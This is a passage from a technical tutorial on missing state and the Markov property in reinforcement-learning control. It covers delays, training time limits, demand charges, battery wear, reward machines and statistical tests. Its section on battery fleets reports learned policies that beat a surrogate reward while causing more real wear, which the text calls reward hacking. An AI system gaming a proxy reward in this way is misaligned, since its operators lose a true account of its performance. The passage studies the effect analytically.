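| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Step 6 has the same level and pending command as step 0, so the cycle of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 repeats forever. The problem starts at step 1, when the first correction has not yet taken effect. The level is still 1, so the rule issues the same correction again.

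The level is 0 at both step 2 and step 5, but it goes to −1 after step 2 and to 1 after step 5, whatever the new command. The level alone therefore lacks the Markov property.

The remedy is to give the controller the pending command and use the rule

$$u(t) = -\big(x(t) + u(t-1)\big)$$

At step 0 this rule gives −(1 + 0) = −1. At step 1 the level is still 1, but the rule gives −(1 − 1) = 0. At step 2 the correction has taken effect, the level is 0, and the rule again gives 0, so the level stays on target. The rule works because $x(t) + u(t-1)$ equals the level at the time the new command starts to act.

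A controller that receives only the level can still settle it by acting more gently. With $u(t) = -0.25\,x(t)$, the level goes 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and falls to about 0.06 after seven steps. If the multiplier's magnitude is more than 1, the swings grow. Alves Neto (2026) notes in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that even small delays can make a stable system unstable.

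### Longer delays and their cost

With a delay of $k$ steps, the tank follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t-k)$. At any moment, $k$ commands are on their way. The level after they have all arrived is

$$x(t+k) = x(t) + u(t-k) + u(t-k+1) + \dots + u(t-1)$$

The best new command is minus this total, which brings the level to zero after $k+1$ steps. To restore the Markov property, the designer replaces $x(t)$ with the augmented state

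$$\big(x(t),\ u(t-k),\ \dots,\ u(t-1)\big)$$

The controller needs all $k$ pending commands, including those that won't act for some time. Suppose $k = 3$ and the designer leaves out the latest one, $u(t-1)$. Two situations could then give the controller the same inputs and develop identically for two steps, but differ on the third. With the full list, the next augmented state depends only on the present one and the new command. At each step, the oldest command acts on the plant and leaves the list, and the new command joins the other end.

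For this tank, the sum of the pending commands would be enough, because their effects on the level add up. On a robot arm, the order of the commands matters, so the controller needs either the whole list or a model that predicts their combined effect.

Late sensor readings have the same remedy. The controller uses the latest reading, which is $k$ steps old, together with the $k$ actions taken since then. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that delays in sensing, computing and acting add up, and that only the total matters for choosing an action.

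The cost of this remedy grows quickly with the delay. If the plant has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ possible actions, the number of augmented states is

$$|S| \times |A|^k$$

For a valve with 11 positions, a one-step delay multiplies the number of states by 11, a three-step delay by 1,331 and a six-step delay by about 1.8 million. A learner that stores its values in a table has to visit every state it might need. A neural network needs only $k$ extra inputs per actuator for a $k$-step delay. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot has 27 inputs and eight motor commands, so a 20-step delay raises the number of inputs to 187. But the network still has to learn how combinations of those commands affect the robot, and Lee and colleagues say that this often makes learning extremely slow.

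Their own method makes random delays constant by holding each reading until the maximum delay has passed. It then adds the recent actions to the policy's inputs, but estimates values over the original states to limit the growth of the state space. They compared it with the standard soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, which ignored the delay.

| Simulated robot | Random policy | SAC, no delay | SAC, delays up to 5 steps | New method, up to 5 steps | New method, up to 20 steps |
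|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −59 | 3,279 | −77 | 3,680 | 1,977 |
| Half Cheetah | −285 | 8,608 | −280 | 5,584 | 3,727 |
| Walker | 2 | 3,306 | 45 | 2,843 | 1,026 |

With delays of up to five steps, SAC did about as badly as random actions on the Ant and Half Cheetah tasks. State aliasing was part of the cause, but SAC also issued no command whenever it had no new reading. The new method recovered much of the lost performance, but less with longer delays.

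Part of that loss is unavoidable. Adding the pending commands to the inputs restores the Markov property, but the commands still arrive late. *At Human Speed* (2018) describes a test on six Atari games in which the learner always received the full list of pending actions. Scores clearly fell on five of the games as the delay rose from 0 to 5 steps (up to a third of a second). The test doesn't show how much of the fall came from slower reactions and how much from the harder learning problem.

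### Delay on a real robot arm

A simulator usually pauses while the software computes the next action, but a real machine keeps moving. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) studied the consequences on a UR5 industrial arm. The policy moved two joints to bring the fingertip to a random target, and its inputs included its previous action.

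The robot arm learned reliably with a wired connection and a new action every 40 milliseconds. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cable with Wi-Fi. The arm sends its sensor readings every 8 milliseconds. These readings arrived 7.8 to 8.6 milliseconds apart by cable, but 0.2 to 127 milliseconds apart by Wi-Fi. Learning got worse over Wi-Fi, and also when the researchers added artificial delays to the wired system.

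The arm's built-in controller caused a further problem because it modifies every command before the joints move. A command's effect on the motor signals was strongest two or three readings later (16 to 24 milliseconds). If the policy acted every 8 milliseconds, several commands would still be taking effect at once. With 40-millisecond steps, most of the response to a command falls within the same step, so a longer step can remove much of the aliasing without extra inputs. However, steps that were too long also slowed learning.

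Mahmood and colleagues also compared velocity commands with position commands. Velocity commands worked directly, and their effects on the motors were concentrated at a single delay. Position commands caused violent movements unless the software smoothed them twice, and their effects were spread over several readings. The policy learned much better with velocity commands. The smoothing kept a running value that is not among the inputs the paper lists, so it may have added another hidden variable.

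These results come from hardware, but they don't isolate the effect of missing information. An unreliable connection also makes the arm harder to control, even when the controller's inputs include exactly which commands are pending.

### The hidden clock in training

Training software can create the same fault even when the plant has perfect sensors and no delay. Most training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes the time left part of the state. If the controller's inputs don't include it, the learner receives conflicting updates for situations that look identical.

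In the earlier hotel example, a reward of −0.2 followed by a state worth −10 gave an update target of −10.0. If the run stops there and the software treats the stop as a real ending, no future reward counts and the target is −0.2. If this happens on one visit in ten, the stored value settles near −9.0, which is wrong both for a task that continues and for one that is about to end.

Pardo and colleagues show how such an error spreads. Their learner moves around a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying still is free, and a run lasts three steps. A cell next to the larger goal is correctly worth 49. From a cell two moves away, a learner without a clock finds that about a third of its moves happen on the last step and earn nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of moving towards the goal becomes

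$$-1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times 49 = 31.3$$

When only one step remains, the learner can't reach the goal, so moving is worth −1 and staying is worth 0. But the stored value of 31.3 makes the learner move anyway.

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the designer should add the remaining time to the controller's inputs. If a battery must be full by 7 a.m., for example, the best charging rate depends on how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues use the example of a car stuck in a queue nine places from an exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision. With plenty of time, the car should wait. If exactly nine steps remain, it must advance on every step, so it has a 13% chance of reaching the exit if it always overtakes, compared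 with 0.2% if it always waits.

If the task has no deadline and the limit only makes training more convenient, the learner should instead keep counting future rewards at the cut-off, by using the stored value of the last state in its update as it would in the middle of a run. The hotel controller does this. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports the two kinds of ending separately, as termination when the state itself ends the run and truncation when time runs out. The library's predecessor did not separate them clearly.

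The choice of remedy affects what the policy does near the time limit. A simulated one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained distance, and the resulting fall came too late to be penalized. That policy is best if the task ends at the limit, but poor if the robot has to keep going. With the other remedy, a robot trained in runs of 200 steps later hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

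Leaving time out of the controller's inputs did little harm in some of Pardo and colleagues' tests. They suggest that a run may be so long that the learner seldom reaches the time limit, or that another input, such as the distance a robot has travelled, may reveal the time. They also suggest that a low discount factor helps, because it reduces the weight of rewards beyond the cut-off.

### What theory guarantees

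Q-learning can still converge without the Markov property, and Chandak and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. The policy that collects the data must stay fixed and keep trying every action in every apparent state, and the long-run statistics of the plant must settle. The stored values then converge to the solution of

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b)$$

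Here $s$ is the apparent state, which is whatever the controller receives or computes from its inputs. The reward $\bar r$ and the transition probabilities $q$ are averages over all the histories that lead to that apparent state. In the pole example, the learner would converge to values like 6 and 6, which are accurate averages but don't help it choose a push. As with the hotel's walls, the averages are no longer accurate once a different policy runs the plant.

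Chandak and colleagues also bound the error. Imagine two forecasts of the next observation, one based on the apparent state and the action, the other on the entire history. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, after any history. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned values differ from the best values achievable with the full history by at most

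$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This supports the idea that a small violation causes a small error, but only for very small violations. With the hotel's discount factor of 0.98, the bound is $2{,}500\,\varepsilon$, and returns range from 0 to 50. If the two forecasts differ by one percentage point, the error is guaranteed only to be at most 25, half the range. If they differ by two points or more, the bound is at least 50, the full range, so it gives no information. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller.

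The convergence result applies to values stored in a table. Kara studied Q-learning that estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features, and found that it may not converge even when the Markov property holds, so missing state is not the only cause. Kara lists exceptions, including cases where the policy that collects the data stays close to the one being learned. None of these results cover neural networks, which most of the learned controllers described so far use.

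### Single faults and combined faults in simulation

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the effect of such faults in controlled simulations of four tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds. Neither included special measures against the faults.

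They first tested one fault at a time. Performance fell as they delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps. Delayed rewards did less harm, and on most tasks performance didn't drop much until the delay reached about 100 steps. Sensors that stuck or dropped out also reduced performance, although brief sticking did less damage than brief dropouts.

To imitate changes in the plant, the researchers took policies trained under normal conditions and tested them with altered properties such as pole length, joint damping and friction. Many failed completely. In other runs, the researchers varied these properties during training, sometimes in cycles that imitated gradual wear followed by repair. Wider variation slowed learning.

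They then combined the faults at three levels of difficulty. The easy level delayed actions and observations by three steps each and rewards by ten. It added moderate noise and gave sensors a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. It also slightly changed the dimensions of three of the simulated bodies and added ten irrelevant inputs. The hard level delayed actions and observations by nine steps each and made sensor faults more frequent and longer. The table shows the average scores for D4PG.

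| Combined faults | Cart and pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

Each of the easy faults left performance close to its best when it occurred alone, but together they cut the walker's score by almost half and the humanoid's by almost 90%. DMPO did even worse on the humanoid, where its score fell from 788 to about 1 at the easy level.

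The combined tests don't show how much of the loss came from missing information. Late commands and noisy motors make the task harder for any controller, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not test a controller that also received its pending actions. Later results from Lee and colleagues suggest that methods designed for delay can recover much of the performance that standard algorithms lose to delay.

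In one of the single-fault tests, adding inputs of pure noise slowed training slightly but left final performance almost unchanged on three of the four tasks. Pending commands are harder to learn from than noise because the network can't simply ignore them, but an unnecessary input probably still does less harm than a missing one.

### When is a missing variable harmless?

Many engineers accept small violations of the Markov property, and good evidence supports them. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' simulations without added faults, the learners did well even though their inputs left out part of the physics engine's internal state. The UR5 robot arm learned reliably although its readings were always slightly late.

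A hidden variable does no direct harm if it doesn't change the best action. At 28 °C, the hotel valve should probably open fully whether the walls are warm or cool. The stored value would be wrong in both cases, but the controller would still choose the right action. Near the target temperature, the best valve position depends on the wall temperature, so leaving it out matters more.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the plant changes and how stable it is. A ten-second delay is only 3% of the hotel controller's five-minute step, but on the UR5 it would be longer than two whole training runs. At the easy level of combined faults, the four-legged robot kept 79% of its score and the humanoid only 11%. A four-legged robot is less likely to fall over before a delayed correction arrives.

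Gradual changes are easy to underestimate. Fouling in a heat exchanger hardly changes from one step to the next, so a violation of the Markov property would barely show up in a day's data. But after a year, the same valve position may deliver much less cooling than it did when the policy was trained. A test lasting a few days on a clean plant would not reveal the problem.

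## What if the cost itself depends on the past?

The Markov property can fail if the reward depends on an earlier event that the controller's inputs leave out, even when the plant has a sensor for every physical variable.

The hotel's penalty for moving the valve is a mild case because it depends only on the current and previous commands. Suppose the controller commands 40%. If the previous command was also 40%, there is no penalty, but if it was 90%, the reward is reduced by the penalty for a 50-point movement. A learner that doesn't see the previous command would average the two outcomes, so it couldn't learn that leaving the valve alone avoids the penalty. Adding the previous command as an input solves the problem. Controllers for plants with delay also need recent commands, but they use them to predict the plant's behavior rather than the reward.

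### A bill for the month's highest load

Many large electricity customers pay a demand charge, which depends on their highest power draw in a billing period. If the rate is $10 per kilowatt and a building draws 40, 60 and 50 kW in three successive intervals of that period, its highest draw is 60 kW and the charge is $600.

A learner needs a cost at every step, and the obvious choice is a formula based on the current load. Let $f(L)$ be the charge for one period at load $L$. If the load stays at $L$ for all three periods, the correct bill is $10L$, so $3f(L) = 10L$ and $f(L)$ has to be $10L/3$. For loads of 40, 60 and 50 kW, that formula gives

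$$133 + 200 + 167 = 500$$

and not 600. It charges for the average load, so a learner would gain nothing by flattening a peak.

Adding a clock doesn't help. Take a month with two periods and let each have its own formula, $f_1$ and $f_2$. A load of 40 kW in just one period should cost 400 dollars, whichever period it is, and no load at all should cost nothing:

$$f_1(40)+f_2(0)=400, \qquad f_1(0)+f_2(40)=400, \qquad f_1(0)+f_2(0)=0$$

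Together, these equations make $f_1(40)+f_2(40)$ equal to 800, but 40 kW in both periods should still cost only 400.

The remedy is to add the highest load so far, $P_t$, to the state and charge for each increase:

$$P_{t+1} = \max(P_t, L_t), \qquad \text{step charge} = 10\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)$$

| Period | Load (kW) | Peak before (kW) | Peak after (kW) | Step charge (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
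| 2 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The step charges add up to 600 dollars. This works for any sequence of loads, because the intermediate peaks cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. A safety limit on the highest temperature in a run has the same structure.

The policy also needs the running peak as an input, even if the training software already tracks it to calculate the charge. Suppose the building is about to draw 60 kW and its battery could supply 10 kW of that. If the peak so far is 40 kW, using the battery avoids 100 dollars of step charges. If the peak is already 70 kW, using the battery doesn't reduce the demand charge, and it may be better to save the energy for later. The load and battery level are the same in both cases, so the policy can't distinguish them without the peak.

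*Optimal Management of the Peak Power Penalty for Smart Grids* (Cai, Esfahani and colleagues, 2021) uses this step charge for three simulated households that share a transformer and a monthly peak charge. It doesn't discount later costs, which matters because the terms cancel only if they all have equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.98 per hour, a 200-dollar increase 100 hours into the month would count as only about 27 dollars at the start of the month.

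The length of the billing period is harder to deal with. In Cai and colleagues' study, the billing period is a month, or 720 hourly steps, but the MPC controller plans only 12 hours ahead. They therefore use reinforcement learning to adjust the controller's settings, including the weight on the peak. In their simulations, this lowered the long-term cost.

In *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage*, Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024) shorten the problem by training on separate days. Their state consists of the time, the battery's charge, the running peak, and the difference between demand and solar production. When the controller is deployed, the peak resets every day or every month, depending on the tariff. On recorded data from an office building with solar panels and a battery, the method reduced bills under both tariffs.

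Training on single days is a problem when the charge is monthly, because a one-day horizon leaves out the rest of the month, even though the running peak describes the past correctly. Early in the month, the policy may use stored energy to cut today's peak, although a higher peak next week would make that saving worthless.

### How much history is enough?

To track a maximum, the state needs only one extra number, the largest value so far. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises this idea to other objectives that are not a plain sum of rewards. If the state includes enough information about past rewards, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which each policy keeps its original return. Storing the whole reward history always works, but the state grows with every step. The paper gives a condition under which a fixed amount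 of memory is enough.

An average, for example, needs only a running total and a count. Computing a median means storing every past reading, because any of them could turn out to be the middle one. Battery wear takes more memory than an average but less than a median.

### Counting cycles in a battery

Charging and discharging wear out a battery, and the damage depends on how deep each cycle is. Real charge levels rise and fall irregularly, with small cycles inside larger ones. Engineers separate these cycles with rainflow counting, a method originally used to count stress cycles in metal.

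Suppose a battery's charge, in tenths of its capacity, rises from 2 to 6, falls to 5, then rises to 9. Rainflow counting treats the dip from 6 to 5 and back as one full cycle of depth 1, and the overall rise from 2 to 9 as a single half cycle of depth 7. If a half cycle of depth $d$ causes $d^2$ units of wear, a rule chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the total wear is $7^2 + 2 \times 1^2 = 51$.

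The charge level alone doesn't determine the wear from the next step. Charging from 6 to 7 adds $5^2 - 4^2 = 9$ units of wear if the rise began at 2, but $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$ units if it began at 5 and no earlier cycle is unfinished.

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, add three numbers to the state: the charge levels at the last three switching points, where the battery changed between charging and discharging. If $\Phi(d)$ is the wear from half a cycle of depth $d$, the cost of a step is

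$$\Phi(\text{depth after the step}) - \Phi(\text{depth before the step})$$

where the depth is the distance from the switching point at which the current movement began. For the example, this gives:

| Charge moves | Depth measured from | Step cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 2 | $4^2 = 16$ |
| 6 to 5 | 6 | $1^2 = 1$ |
| 5 to 6 | 5 | $1^2 = 1$ |
| 6 to 9 | 2 | $7^2 - 4^2 = 33$ |

When the charge climbs back to 6, the small cycle is complete. The method then deletes the points at 6 and 5 and measures from 2 again. The costs add up to 51, which matches the rainflow total.

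Kwon and Zhu state that the step costs always equal the rainflow total, but their proof covers only one small cycle inside a larger movement. Three points are too few for deeper nesting. If the charge goes 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, rainflow counting gives half a cycle of depth 6 and full cycles of depths 4 and 2, which total $36 + 32 + 8 = 76$. The three-point method gives 74 because it discards the points at 0 and 5 before they are needed. An exact method has to keep every switching point whose cycle is still open, and the number of such points has no fixed limit.

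The approximation was still useful in simulation. Kwon and Zhu trained a neural-network version of Q-learning to run a 200 kWh battery that earned money by trading energy and helping to stabilise the grid. The training data were recorded electricity prices and grid signals. They compared it with the same learner using a simpler cost, equal for every unit of energy moved. Over 60 test days, the version with switching points earned more total reward on 73% of days, and on 82% when they doubled the price of wear. Most of the gain came from reduced wear.

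Even if the state contains all the relevant history, the reward can still be a poor proxy for wear, because the wear formula is a separate source of error. Kwon and Zhu use $\Phi(d) = \alpha e^{\beta d}$, which, with their constants, gives about 31% less wear for one cycle of 50% depth than for two cycles of 25%. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula proportional to $d^{2.03}$, which gives about twice as much wear for the single deep cycle as for the two shallow ones. The exponential formula gives less wear for the deep cycle only because it assigns a fixed amount, $\alpha$, to every half cycle, however small. Because the step costs are differences, that amount cancels out of them, and a learner trained on them would prefer the two shallow cycles.

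### A surrogate reward for a battery fleet

In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) deliberately left some of the relevant history out of the policy's inputs. The policy divides work between two simulated batteries so that together they follow a grid signal as closely as possible. The reward penalises each battery for moving further from its relevant switching point. They recognise that tracking this point requires a list of earlier ones, because completing a small cycle can bring an older point back into use. Of these points, the policy's inputs include only the latest relevant one for each battery.

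They call this reward a surrogate and score the finished policies with full rainflow counting. The table shows two of their tests with an artificial grid signal. The proportional policy divides the work according to battery capacity, and the greedy policy picks the action with the best immediate reward.

| Battery capacities | Policy | Surrogate reward (higher is better) | Rainflow wear, both batteries |
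|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | Proportional | −41.64 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 5 | Greedy | −28.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 and 5 | Learned | −24.57 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 10 | Proportional | −50.46 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 10 | Greedy | −47.27 | 0.47 |
| 10 and 10 | Learned | −44.88 | 0.16 |

The learned policy had the best reward with both battery sizes, but it caused by far the least wear with the larger batteries and the most with the smaller ones. The greedy policy also beat the proportional one on reward in the larger system while causing over 50% more wear. These high-wear results are small cases of reward hacking, which rainflow scoring exposed. One likely cause is that the reward and the final score use different formulas for how wear grows with depth. Training also discounts later wear, unlike the final score.

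The results were more consistent on a recorded grid signal. For two batteries of capacity 100, the learned policy caused 55% less wear than the proportional policy and 22% less than the greedy one. But in four of the eleven fleets, its results were identical to the greedy policy's. Srinivasa and colleagues trained and tested on the same recording, so it is unclear how well the policies would do on a new signal.

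### Training through the wear calculation

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues avoid step costs by having a neural network output a complete charging schedule from a forecast of the day's solar power, demand and prices. During training, a battery model calculates the resulting charge levels, and full rainflow counting gives the exact wear. Small changes in the schedule usually alter only the depths of the cycles, not which cycles occur, so the software can calculate how the wear would change and adjust the network accordingly.

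For comparison, a PPO agent was trained on the same problem. Its inputs were the forecast, the battery's charge and the time. Its reward deducted the cost of energy at each step and the cost of the whole day's wear at the last step. The table gives total costs in dollars over ten simulated test days. The benchmark is a conventional optimiser that uses an approximate wear cost, but all the schedules are scored with exact rainflow wear.

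| Method | Energy | Wear | Total | Gap to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark optimiser | 28.55 | 0.58 | 29.13 | – |
| Predictive network, exact wear | 29.01 | 0.62 | 29.63 | +1.74% |
| Predictive network, approximate wear | 31.35 | 0.15 | 31.50 | +8.14% |
| PPO with safety filter | 34.18 | 0.16 | 34.34 | +17.9% |
| PPO without safety filter | 35.62 | 0.20 | 35.82 | +23.0% |

The two predictive networks have the same design, so the gap between them is good evidence that the exact wear calculation helped in training. The benchmark's result shows that an approximate wear cost can also produce a good schedule if the optimiser is strong enough. The network's main advantage over the benchmark was speed, taking 0.04 seconds per day instead of 9.4.

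Without the switching points, PPO's inputs no longer include all the charge levels that determine the final wear cost. A policy could still represent the best schedule, because the forecast fixes everything outside the battery for the whole day, so any schedule can be written as a function of forecast and time. The missing history could have contributed to PPO's poor result by making returns harder to estimate during training. However, PPO's wear cost was very low, and it lost money on energy. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues think that PPO struggled to choose between charging, discharging and idling over long stretches. They did not test a version of PPO with switching points and step costs, which would help to separate these explanations.

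### Following progress with a reward machine

Some rewards depend on which stage of a task the plant has reached. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a reward that the agent receives only the first time a condition holds. A single yes-or-no flag is enough to record whether the condition has already held.

A reward machine extends the flag to tasks with more stages. It is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. If $u$ is the machine's present state and $e$ is the set of events that have just occurred, two functions define what happens:

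$$u' = \delta_u(u,e), \qquad r = \delta_r(u,e)$$

One gives the machine's next state and the other gives the reward. The policy receives $u$ along with its usual inputs.

In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a simulated agent that moves between three rooms and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. Their reward machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent presses the button and then finds the green room empty, the machine moves to the state for a cookie in the blue room. Adding the machine's state to the agent's observations gives them the Markov property, which they lack on their own.

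A machine with only one state could produce exactly the same rewards, because eating a cookie always earns 1, but it would be useless as memory. A machine that calculates the reward correctly may therefore not contain all the information the policy needs.

The explicit structure can also speed up learning. From one recorded step, the software can calculate the reward and next machine state for every possible starting state of the machine, and update the policy for each. This method converges to the best policy when the learner stores its values in a table and fully observes the environment's state. It can mislead the learner if observation is only partial, for example by using the experience of eating a cookie in the green room to update the policy for when the cookie is in the blue room.

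Reward machines suit procedures with a few distinct stages, such as filling, heating and draining a tank. They are awkward for quantities like a running peak. Recording a peak to the nearest kilowatt between 0 and 100 would take 101 machine states, whereas a single numeric variable could store it. Reward machines also need reliable detectors for the events that change their state.

### Tasks beyond any Markov reward

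Adding the right memory to the state has made every history-dependent cost so far Markov. Without that memory, no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of individual runs. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state contains only the agent's position.

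The reasoning is easiest to follow with two states. Suppose a plant alternates between day and night, and the controller chooses pump A or pump B in each. To share the wear, the engineers want it to use a different pump at night than by day, and they don't mind which pump gets which shift. Let $d_A$ be the total contribution to the return from using pump A by day, $n_A$ the contribution from using it at night, and so on. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to

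$$(d_A + n_B) + (d_B + n_A)$$

The two unacceptable policies, which use the same pump all the time, have returns that add up to

$$(d_A + n_A) + (d_B + n_B)$$

These sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the state also includes the last pump used, a reward of 1 for switching pumps solves the problem.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, then either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. The algorithm needs an exact model of the environment, which engineers rarely have for a physical plant.

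Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a demanding definition, in which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. They point out that if the aim is just to make one particular policy the best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. They prefer the stricter definition because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They prove limits for three kinds of task:

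- Several objectives: a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Ranking policies by whichever objective they serve worst is generally impossible.
- Attitudes to risk: if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second reward can turn the return into a risk-averse version of itself in every possible run. For example, an engineer may prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5.
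- Possibilities: no single reward expresses an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" in every environment.

### What memory can and cannot fix

Memory can fix the example with the certain 5. Skalse and Abate explain their result by noting that whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the controller has already collected. That suggests adding the total so far, $W$, to the state. Let $U$ be a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root, and let the new reward at each step be

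$$U(W + r) - U(W)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to $U$ of the final total, minus a constant, just as the step charges add up to the demand charge. The certain return of 5 is then worth $\sqrt{5} = 2.24$ and the gamble $0.5 \times \sqrt{11} = 1.66$, so the policy with the certain return ranks higher.

Memory within a run doesn't help if the objective compares different runs. Suppose a building's energy use should vary as little as possible from day to day, and each day is one run. Under one policy the building always uses 10 kWh a day, and under another it always uses 20, so neither policy has any variance. A third policy tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, which gives a variance of 25. Any reward based only on what happens within a day, even with perfect memory of that day, gives the coin-tossing policy an expected return halfway between the other two. If the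 two steady policies have equal returns, as they should under this objective, the coin-tossing policy ties with them, although it should rank last.

The same argument applies to ranking policies by the objective they serve worst on average. For example, a chiller might be able to keep only one of two tenants comfortable each day. Choosing the tenant by coin toss gives each of them half the days on average, which is better for the worse-off tenant than always serving the other one. But the coin toss's return is again the average of the returns from always serving one tenant and always serving the other, so it can't exceed both. Engineers could treat a month as one run, store each tenant's comfortable days, and reward equal shares within that month, but that is a slightly different objective. Otherwise, they need an algorithm designed for the original objective, and Skalse and Abate list several.

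Instructions about what the plant could do require a model of the plant more than a memory of its past. A designer who knows a drone's battery and motors could work out which positions and charge levels still allow it to fly home, and penalise all the others. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward always exists for a single known environment. But the calculation holds only under the conditions the designer assumed, and an ageing battery or a strong headwind would leave the drone unable to get home from some of the unpenalised states.

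## How can missing state be detected and restored?

An engineer who suspects that a controller's inputs omit part of the state can check the plant's logs before changing anything. The basic test is to predict the next observation from the present observation and action, then add older observations and actions to the predictor's inputs. If the predictions improve, the present inputs lack the Markov property.

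In the tank with a one-step delay, the level cycled through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. When the level is 1, the next one is either 1 or 0, so the best guess is 0.5. When the level is 0, the next one is −1 or 1, so the best guess is 0. Over the whole cycle, guesses from the present level have a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding the present command doesn't help, because the rule calculates it from the level. But the next level always equals the present level minus the previous one, so adding the previous level reduces the error to zero.

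If the prediction doesn't improve, state may still be missing. The log may be too short, the predictor may be too crude to use the history, or the hidden variable may have stayed constant during the recording. A test that predicts only sensor readings also can't detect a reward that depends on history. To detect a demand charge, for example, the engineer has to predict the charge too.

### The forward-backward test

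In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a formal statistical test. Comparing average predictions isn't enough, because the past can change the spread of the next reading without changing its average. They therefore predict the sine and cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the readings. If two sets of readings have the same average sines and cosines for every choice of weights, they have the same probability distribution.

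The test has five steps:

1. Train a forward predictor, which estimates the wave for the next observation from the present observation and action.
2. Train a backward predictor, which estimates the wave for the previous observation and action from the present ones.
3. On recorded runs left out of training, multiply the forward errors by the backward errors and average the products.
4. Repeat this for 100 random choices of weights and for several gaps between past and future, and keep the largest result.
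5. Simulate how large that result would get by chance under the Markov property, and reject the property if the real figure is larger.

In symbols, the Markov property implies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e^{i\mu^\top S_{t+q+1}}-\varphi(\mu\mid X_{t+q})\big)\big(e^{i\nu^\top X_{t-1}}-\psi(\nu\mid X_t)\big)\Big]=0$$

where $S$ is the observation, $X$ is the observation and action together, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the random weights, $q$ is the gap, and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the forward and backward predictors.

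The forward error is the part of the future that the present doesn't explain, and the backward error is the part of the past that it doesn't explain. Under the Markov property, the two errors are unrelated. A hidden variable such as wall temperature affects both, so they vary together. In the tank, using plain levels instead of waves, each forward error is the negative of the backward error, and their average product is −0.5. Using both directions also makes the test less sensitive to prediction mistakes, because under the Markov property the expected product is zero if either predictor is exactly right.

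The test needs at least two recorded runs and predictors that become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. It also assumes that a fixed rule chose the actions from the present observation alone. Logs from a PI controller violate this assumption unless they include the controller's integral term. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024), which also estimates how much history a process needs, assumes that the statistics of the observations don't change over time, as they would with fouling or changing seasons. Shi and colleagues say their test remains valid without that assumption.

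One way to choose a history length is to test the latest observation alone, then the latest two with the action between them, and so on, stopping at the first length for which the test doesn't reject the Markov property. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies this rule to recorded driving. The rule is biased towards short histories when data are scarce, because the test then has little power to detect violations of the Markov property.

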